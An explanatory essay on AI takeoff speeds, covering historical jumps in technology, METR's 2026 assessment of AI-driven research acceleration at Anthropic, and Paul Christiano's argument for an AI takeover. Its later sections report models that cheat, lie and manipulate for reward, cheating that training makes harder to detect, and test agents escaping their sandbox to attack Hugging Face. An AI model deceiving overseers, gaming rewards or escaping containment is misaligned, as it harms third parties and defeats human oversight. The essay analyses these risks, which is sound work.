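Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Large, clear jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends. That share overstates how common jumps are in general, because the group picked trends in which it thought they were likely. Jumps were also infrequent, at about one per thousand years in each trend. But on average they made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress, a figure that matters more if AI packs a century of progress into a few years. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*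 finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but treats the question as open.

The survey supports Christiano's point that progress is smoother in whatever developers are trying hardest to improve. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, including the unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. This was possibly because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and was willing to accept a small payload and poor accuracy. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

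Transatlantic travel shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they couldn't set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI research could also speed up suddenly if labs needed people until AI could do every step of the work.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve people expected. The *Great Eastern*, a huge nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward.

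Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends with a sharp change of rate, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Hanson and the many dimensions of intelligence

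The economist Robin Hanson expects gradual change for a different reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that AI would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Gears made steam engines possible and steam engines made railways possible, but industrialization didn't happen at any single moment. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But his argument about many separate inventions doesn't depend on it.

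In a later essay, Hanson framed the disagreement as a question about how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has only a few, an AI that became superhuman in a few key areas could easily learn everything else. If it has many, developers will have to put a lot of work into each area. As an example, Hanson says a country could do fairly well by teaching its students only mathematics and giving the best students its most important jobs, because people good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But the country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world, because the world doesn't want much of it.

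Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware for applying the same large inherited library of task-specific methods, and that they don't owe much to a few general tricks for learning. If AI is similar, runaway progress in mathematics and coding would not help it learn other jobs much faster, and AI would still take decades to spread through the economy. He makes an exception for security, because an AI that was far better than all others at military coding could upset the balance of power, though this matters less if many companies sell similar systems.

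Hanson and Patel both think AI has done so well in mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to check, but they disagree about what follows. If AI developers had to work separately on 500 occupations and could finish 25 a year, the work would take 20 years. Automated researchers working 50 times as fast would finish in less than five months. So the need to automate many separate skills isn't enough to make the change slow. Hanson's case for slow change holds only if each occupation also depends on something that faster research can't provide, such as months of feedback from patients or customers.

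Language models are evidence against the strongest form of Hanson's view, since training on text from many fields improved them in many fields at once. Yudkowsky notes that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But AI's weaker performance outside mathematics and coding suggests that Hanson is at least partly right.

### Quick invention, slow diffusion

AI could learn every job quickly and still change the world slowly, if people were slow to use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*. In their sense of the word, a "normal" technology can still transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this change into stages.

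| Stage | Part of the process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Invention | Large language models |
| Products and applications | Innovation | A code editor that uses AI |
| Early adoption | Diffusion | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Diffusion | Extreme personalization |

Each stage moves at its own speed. A lab can train a better language model in months, but a company still has to build a reliable product from it, and users then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do because organizations and regulators limit the pace. They also think exam scores and benchmarks are weak evidence of economic effects, because they measure progress in methods, not how useful products are.

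*AGI is not a milestone*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in May 2025, goes further. It argues that no particular level of capability has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain. In the outline of the original essay, they also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". That claim is much more contentious, and the argument about slow adoption doesn't need it, because even a coherent superintelligence might have to wait for a licence.

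In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor clarified their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* but did not withdraw it. They describe it as close to a tautology, but worth stating because so many people hold the opposite view. Interest in their original essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange, since a single product is little evidence about the long-run path of AI. By the same reasoning, a single impressive model doesn't refute their thesis. Faster adoption in hospitals, courts and factories would be better evidence against it. In 2026 they applied the framework to legal services, arguing that AI won't automatically lower prices.

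Yudkowsky partly agrees. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. If a vaccine took 300 days in total, the faster design would shorten the wait by about 0.3 percent. But he sees this delay as a reason to expect sudden change. Institutions can hold back AI that needs their approval, so people see little change until an AI arrives that can act without it. Slow adoption therefore supports the gradual view only while AI must go through institutions to have large effects.

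### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The vaccine and the partly automated research project are both examples of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that also applies to ordinary jobs. Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI makes 80 percent of that work ten times faster. The 32 affected hours shrink to 3.2, and the other 8 stay the same. The week's work now takes 11.2 hours, which is only about 3.6 times faster.

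| Speed-up of the 80 percent | Hours for the week's work | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 11.2 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 8.3 | 4.8 times |
| Without limit | 8 | 5 times |

If AI does 80 percent of a 40-hour job ten times faster, the whole job takes 11.2 hours. Making the AI ten times faster again saves less than three more hours. No improvement in the automated part can make the whole job more than five times faster, because the other 8 hours remain. After the first tenfold gain, it would be better to work on those 8 hours. Halving them would cut the total to 7.2 hours and make the job 5.6 times faster, which is more than any further gain in the automated part could achieve.

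The same rule applies to the whole economy, which is another reason that rapid progress in AI can barely show up in output. Suppose half of all spending is on things that AI can make cheaper, and people keep buying everything in the same proportions. If those things become 10 times cheaper, the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, it buys almost exactly twice as much.

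The limit of five holds only while the remaining 20 percent stays as slow as it was. A new firm might design its work to avoid most of those hours, such as those spent on meetings and approvals. The disagreement over how much people and AI will need each other therefore matters a great deal for takeoff speeds. The gradual view looks strong if people remain necessary for even a small part of most jobs, but the bottleneck disappears if AI firms can do without them.

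### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combines the threshold and gradual views. Altman (2025) opens *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he also writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", as people get used to each new wonder and soon expect it as a minimum. He thinks society won't adopt a new social contract all at once, but that the gradual changes will look large in a few decades.

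Altman can consistently claim both that humanity has passed a point of no return and that life will go on changing gradually. Someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon, even though there is no way back. But he gives much more support for the gradual change than for the point of no return. He says that AI tools already help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, that AI's economic value is paying for more data centres, and that robots may eventually build more robots. These feedback loops could speed up growth, but they are not evidence that it is already too late to stop.

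Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the essay's optimism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He isn't reassured that life still feels normal, because superintelligence would make the world strange only once it was built. He also thinks people haven't yet worked out how to use the AI they have, so its effects so far are a poor guide to what it can do.

Mowshowitz objects mainly to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that people adapted to earlier technologies because these were tools that made them more capable, but that they can't adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something far better than they are at everything. Altman expects people to merge gradually with AI. Mowshowitz answers with the example of chess, where a human and a computer together could briefly beat a computer alone, until the human no longer added anything. A gradual change can therefore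 end with people having no role. Altman says developers must first solve the problem of making AI act on what people really want over the long term, but Mowshowitz complains that the essay offers no plan for doing it.

Mowshowitz is more convincing about "gentle" than about "bit by bit". The chess example describes a gradual change, with a period of cooperation in the middle, and shows that the speed of a change and its outcome are separate questions. Altman's essay gives more reason to expect gradual change than a good outcome.

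### Continuous change can be fast

Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, expects continuous progress that most people would find extremely fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

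Christiano's forecast can be just as dramatic. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticizes his argument about evolution, notes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. If world output doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, that would be a slow takeoff by his test. The economy would grow to 16 times its size in 15 years, which would take a century at today's rate of growth.

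## Evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI research can run away only if AI speeds it up and the faster research produces AI that speeds it up further. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence of a speed-up at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Evidence that this speed-up was causing further speed-ups was much weaker, partly because the faster progress had lasted only about a year.

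### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

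METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It reached this estimate after seeing test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Its researchers disagreed among themselves, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

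The main number comes from Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score so that people can compare models over several years. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That ratio depends heavily on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the early scores happened to understate a true rate of 13.5 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4.

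METR thinks this may have happened, since there is reason to believe that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores would be the misleading ones and the higher ratio would be more accurate. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the index.

The private index may still be the better one for this purpose. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed the evidence in spring 2026, could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from the public one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more multi-step tasks that an AI completes on its own, while the top of Epoch's scale depends more on mathematics. Coding matters more to a feedback loop in AI research, so he would watch Anthropic's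 index most closely. But Anthropic both chooses the tests and trains the models being tested. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and so may overstate general progress, although it has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

A larger problem is that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

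His reason is sensible, but the public still has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR had seen all of it when it reached its conclusion. However, METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

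### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. Its August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September the company still found no sustained twofold acceleration. These statements are closer to METR's conclusion than they appear.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than the difference between those phrases.

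Newer models account for most of the rest. According to TheZvi, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. Infobae explains in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR reached 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. This is consistent with the estimate of "at least 1.5". The word "sustained" also sets a stricter test, because one fast year doesn't show that the pace will last.

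The exact figure matters more when a company's safety rules depend on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment of Anthropic, saying that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by TheZvi). People with similar evidence could therefore disagree about whether a formal threshold had already been crossed.

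### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute grows every year, which accounts for part of the ordinary rise in scores, but it can explain a steeper rise only if compute starts growing faster than before. For example, if a company quadruples its training compute every year, that growth can't explain why progress suddenly became twice as fast. METR could check this because it had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, but readers without those figures can't repeat the check.

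With training compute ruled out, METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks 80 percent is too high because it leaves out a different use of computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI lets them produce twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to separate the two effects:

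software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling L alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling C alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it exactly twice as fast.

By this formula, labour supplies 55 percent of the gain when labour and compute grow at the same rate. If we apply that share to METR's 80 percent, AI's direct contribution falls to 44 percent. Tadepalli himself concludes that it is less than half, and says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

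Dividing the credit is partly a matter of convention, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips if AI had not made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for an intelligence explosion, because a loop that needs more chips in every round is limited by how fast the company can get them. Tadepalli doesn't dismiss a loop that runs on better software alone. In a model he published in October 2026, 49 percent of simulations ended in a software-driven explosion, though that figure is only as reliable a forecast as the assumptions he simulated.

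### From faster work to faster progress

Individual researchers at Anthropic report much larger gains than the company as a whole has made. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

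METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. An earlier METR review (2026) found similar faults in a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". Output counts are also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

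Even an accurate measure of faster work would overstate the gain in research, because speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better methods require experiments as well as labour. Better methods supply perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, and more training compute and data supply the rest.

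We can reverse this reasoning to find how much AI must help for METR's conclusion to hold. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose better software supplies 70 percent of progress and the other 30 percent continues at its old pace. Software progress then has to be 2.14 times as fast, because 0.7 × 2.14 + 0.3 comes to 1.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, this takes four times as much research labour if there is no extra compute for experiments, since 4^0.55 is 2.14.

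Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one meaning of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI help but technical employees who each did four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. When he wrote the post, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provided this much help, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if they did. TheZvi reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

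Tadepalli's explanation makes METR's result easier to believe. If compute for experiments grew in proportion to research labour, each would need to be only 2.14 times as large. The newer internal models may also be far more useful than the ones Greenblatt was judging. But the staff's figure of 12 looks too high. Even without extra compute for experiments, it would make software progress 3.9 times faster and overall progress about 3 times faster, which is at the very top of the range METR considers plausible.

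These calculations assume that AI adds to human labour in a simple way. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people rather than doing research by itself, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. By late 2026, Anthropic's research was faster but still led by people, and the change that the threshold view treats as decisive, in which people no longer limit the pace, had not happened.

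### A single step or a curve that keeps bending

A doubling of the pace could come from a single improvement in method, after which progress continues along a steeper straight line, or it could be an early part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. The index makes the difference easier to see, because each point on it seems to represent a roughly equal percentage improvement. If so, a straight line on the index means exponential growth, and hyperbolic growth would bend upwards.

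Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared these shapes directly. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI capability, then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. This guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it can fit random variation in the data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep after it. This slightly favours a one-time change over hyperbolic growth, but doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, because other curves that bend upwards also fitted well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests how well models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. It showed no acceleration, which is some evidence against the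 view that AI research itself was the skill speeding up.

The two shapes are hard to tell apart because they can stay close for years. In the table below, one imaginary index rises by 10 points a year for two years and then by 20 points a year. The other rises along a steadily steepening curve.

| Year | Two straight lines | Smooth upward curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
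| 3 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 100 | 120 |
| 8 | 140 | 200 |

For the first four years, the two curves are never more than 2.5 points apart. The uncertainty about a single model on Epoch AI's real index can be larger than that. Epoch AI's published table lists GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, at 128.8, with a plausible range of 124.2 to 130.7. A forecaster could therefore fit either curve to four years of such data, and would predict very different futures depending on which one they chose.

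AI progress has already sped up once without AI taking over research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew 90 percent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

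The scores of models without reasoning support this explanation. The best score among them rose 7 points in the nine months to February 2025, or between 9 and 10 points a year. Among all models, the best score rose about 25 points, or nearly 17 a year, in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in November 2025. So a new training method alone seems able to nearly double the pace.

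METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes that faster period. Anthropic's acceleration came about 18 months after the earlier one and added to it. In rough data, steady acceleration and two unrelated improvements would both look like two steps close together, so the sequence is only weak evidence of a feedback loop.

The later step also depends on models that the public can't test. TheZvi accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this reading out. METR's data included three of them, which The Indian Express identifies by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The case for a lasting change in the rate of progress will be much stronger if their scores hold up after release,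 and weaker if they turn out to be unusually good at the tests in Anthropic's index.

### Rising costs and the comparison with mathematics

Much like the sceptics, METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would need a remarkable increase in its other inputs. After the assessment, METR reported no sign of strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. These findings deserve some weight because METR had expected otherwise, but it isn't confident in them. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

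Garicano and Imas's objection is about how much research effort each improvement takes, so a faster pace alone does not answer it. In the r model, a company whose software doubles in quality every six months must double its research effort each year to keep that pace if r is 2, and increase it sixteenfold if r is 0.5. In either case, Anthropic could have doubled its pace by adding enough work from people, AI and chips. To answer the objection, someone would have to show how much more research each new point on the index required.

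Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself is also compatible with METR's result. If the loop is five times too weak, each gain in speed leads to a further gain one-fifth as large. An initial gain of 1 then leads to 0.2, then 0.04, and the total never passes 1.25. If the loop is ten times too weak, the total stops at about 1.11. AI could still make research much faster, because each new model might be a better assistant than the last for reasons that have little to do with the loop. METR measured how fast Anthropic is going, while Naam's argument is about how much of the speedup from the next generation of models will be due to the current one, which is harder to measure.

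Patel built much of his case on the mathematics results of 2026. Those results are a fair comparison for the tasks METR mostly measured, where answers are easy to check, but a poor one for choosing which questions to study or running experiments that take weeks.

Claims about AI's contributions to research differ in how easily they can be verified. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the company that built the AI. Expert readers have to check a proof written in ordinary prose, and a company's announcement doesn't replace either check. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic is harder still to verify, because it depends on private scores and on a guess about what would have happened without AI.

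### Forecasts after METR's report

TheZvi reports that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress. He says the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

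These dates fit the AI Futures Project's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the forecasts extend trends from the same company over the same short period. Extrapolating also means assuming that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at over 50 percent and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent, but they differ by less than it might appear. Someone who thought the chance was 20 percent before hearing of METR's result would have put the odds at one to four. If a doubling of the pace was certain to show up at this stage when an explosion was coming, but had an even chance of showing up when one was not, the result would double those odds to one to two, a chance of 33 percent. To reach 50 percent, the person would need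 a result that was four times as likely if an explosion was coming than if one was not. Whether METR's finding is such strong evidence depends on how often one thinks ordinary improvements in method double the pace, and Epoch's history suggests that this isn't rare.

The next year of progress should be much better evidence. If the pace doubled in a single step in October 2025 and stayed there, the past year brought two years of progress at the old rate, and the next year will bring two more. But the past year's total would be the same if the pace had climbed steadily over the year to three times the old rate. If it kept climbing by the same amount each year, it would reach five times the old rate a year later, and the next year would bring four years of progress.

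After six months, the totals would be 1 for the single step and 1.75 for the continuing climb. With uncertainty as wide as METR's, that gap would be a strong hint at best. By the autumn of 2027, the difference between two and four should be easy to see, if Anthropic and other companies report their internal models' scores on a fixed set of tests. McCandlish has promised a report on Anthropic's progress, which could help sooner if it shows whether the pace rose throughout the past year or jumped once and levelled off.

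Tadepalli's objection would still hold if the pace kept rising but Anthropic also kept adding experimental chips at a faster rate. The most useful evidence would be a pace that kept rising through 2027 while the company's compute for training and experiments grew no faster than before.

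## Whether humans would lose control in one escape or by degrees

Even if AI research keeps getting faster through 2027, measurements of its pace won't show whether people can still stop it. Some people expect humans to lose control in a single episode, when AI systems overpower those who run them. Others expect humans to hand over control bit by bit, without any AI having to fight for it.

### Escape, independence and the power to reverse course

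News reports about AI "escaping" often confuse three events. An AI may leave its sandbox, the closed computer system in which a company tests it. It may become independent, pursuing its own goals and keeping itself running without human help. Or people may lose control in a way that none of their later decisions can reverse.

Each can happen without the other two.

| Event | How it could happen alone |
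|---|---|
| AI leaves its test environment | An AI breaks out to finish a task that its developers set, and they shut it down |
| AI becomes independent | An AI that was never in a test environment pays for its own servers, until the owner of the servers cuts it off |
| People lose the power to reverse course | Every AI obeys its owner, but competition ruins any firm or government that goes back to relying on people |

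People pass the point of no return only when they can no longer reverse course. An escape or an independent AI makes that more likely, but people can recover from either if they can still find the AI and switch it off.

### Christiano's case for a takeover

Christiano, who argued against sudden jumps in the takeoff debate, now gives one of the best-known warnings of a sudden loss of control. In November 2026 he said in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what people intend, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, but he was speaking for himself.

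This is less of a reversal than it seems. TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. AI could improve without a jump and still reach a level where people can no longer stop it.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense doesn't require an AI to leave its test environment first. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

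His argument has four steps, which he set out in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*:

1. AI companies automate all of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to do this within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. The automated researchers set off an intelligence explosion. Within six months, AI methods could advance more than they have in the near-decade since the transformer, and the result would be superintelligence.
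3. The new systems want the wrong things. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could give the agents a reason to seek power and hide what they are doing.
4. Nobody has found a robust way to prevent this by the time superintelligence arrives, so people lose control permanently, and most of them could die.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each had a 60 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 13 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 41 percent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree a great deal about the conclusion.

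Christiano's recent evidence mostly concerns the first two steps. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now complete about 40 percent. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. Like Patel, he thinks machine learning could go the same way. BetaKit (2026) reports that he calls the field "messier" than mathematics but points out that it attracts far more investment. Over two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two-thirds, though he said the data deserved low confidence.

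The third step rests on how current models behave. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. This is good evidence that companies can't yet reliably control what their models pursue, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to rule the world, since a model can cheat on a test without having any goal beyond it. Christiano answers that more capable systems could come to treat people as obstacles to a high score, and that a system with the goal of keeping its score high would have a reason to remove them.

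### What his probabilities mean

Christiano has given several figures that are easy to confuse. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). He gave other figures in his statement on joining the board and in his November talks.

| When he gave it | Estimate | What it covers |
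|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 to 20 percent | A takeover in which many or most people die, with no date given |
| September 2026 | 4 percent within a year, 15 percent within three | Loss of control, allowing for how people are likely to respond |
| November 2026 | About 50 percent | A takeover, if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| November 2026 | "More like" 10 percent than 1 percent | A takeover within a year |
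| November 2026 | About 33 percent | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |

The 50 percent figure assumes that companies go as fast as they can, which Christiano doesn't expect. It fits his other figures. Suppose nobody slows down, superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and half of such arrivals lead to a takeover within that year. The risk for the year is then about 17 percent, and he told Patel that at full speed it would be significantly more than 10 percent.

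His estimate for the coming year may also have changed less than it seems. Proportionally, 4 percent was already closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. If all of the risk came from sustained acceleration, an increase in the chance of such acceleration from 50 percent to two-thirds would by itself raise the risk from 4 percent to a little over 5 percent.

Christiano says he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate his figures. The figures show how worried he is and help to compare his views over time, but they add no evidence to the argument, so anyone who doubts one of the four steps has no reason to accept the figures.

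### Why people might notice too late

If companies could see a takeover coming, they could stop training the systems involved. Christiano told Patel that the companies' methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they would need AI systems to check other AI systems. The checkers might have the same faults as the systems they check.

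Training can also remove the warning signs without removing the problem. When developers penalize cheating, their models sometimes learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose a company's AI systems cheat on 200 tasks a month and reviewers catch 100 of them. After new training, the reviewers catch only 20. The company couldn't tell from its records whether the systems now cheat on 40 tasks and reviewers still catch half, or the systems still cheat on 200 and reviewers catch only one in ten.

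Even a company that noticed in time might find it hard to stop. Christiano told Patel that the leading labs' security is too weak to prevent leaks of very powerful systems or the methods for building them. A company that paused might soon face a rival that had stolen its work and kept going. In his second lecture he added that people who relied on AI would be reluctant to switch it off while others kept using it, and that the AI might disrupt their attempts to coordinate.

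His case for late detection is stronger than his case for a takeover within three years. It applies whether superintelligence arrives in one year or in fifteen, and it requires only ordinary failures of supervision. But more time would let companies improve their security and checks, so the risk from late detection depends partly on how fast AI develops.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*. OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

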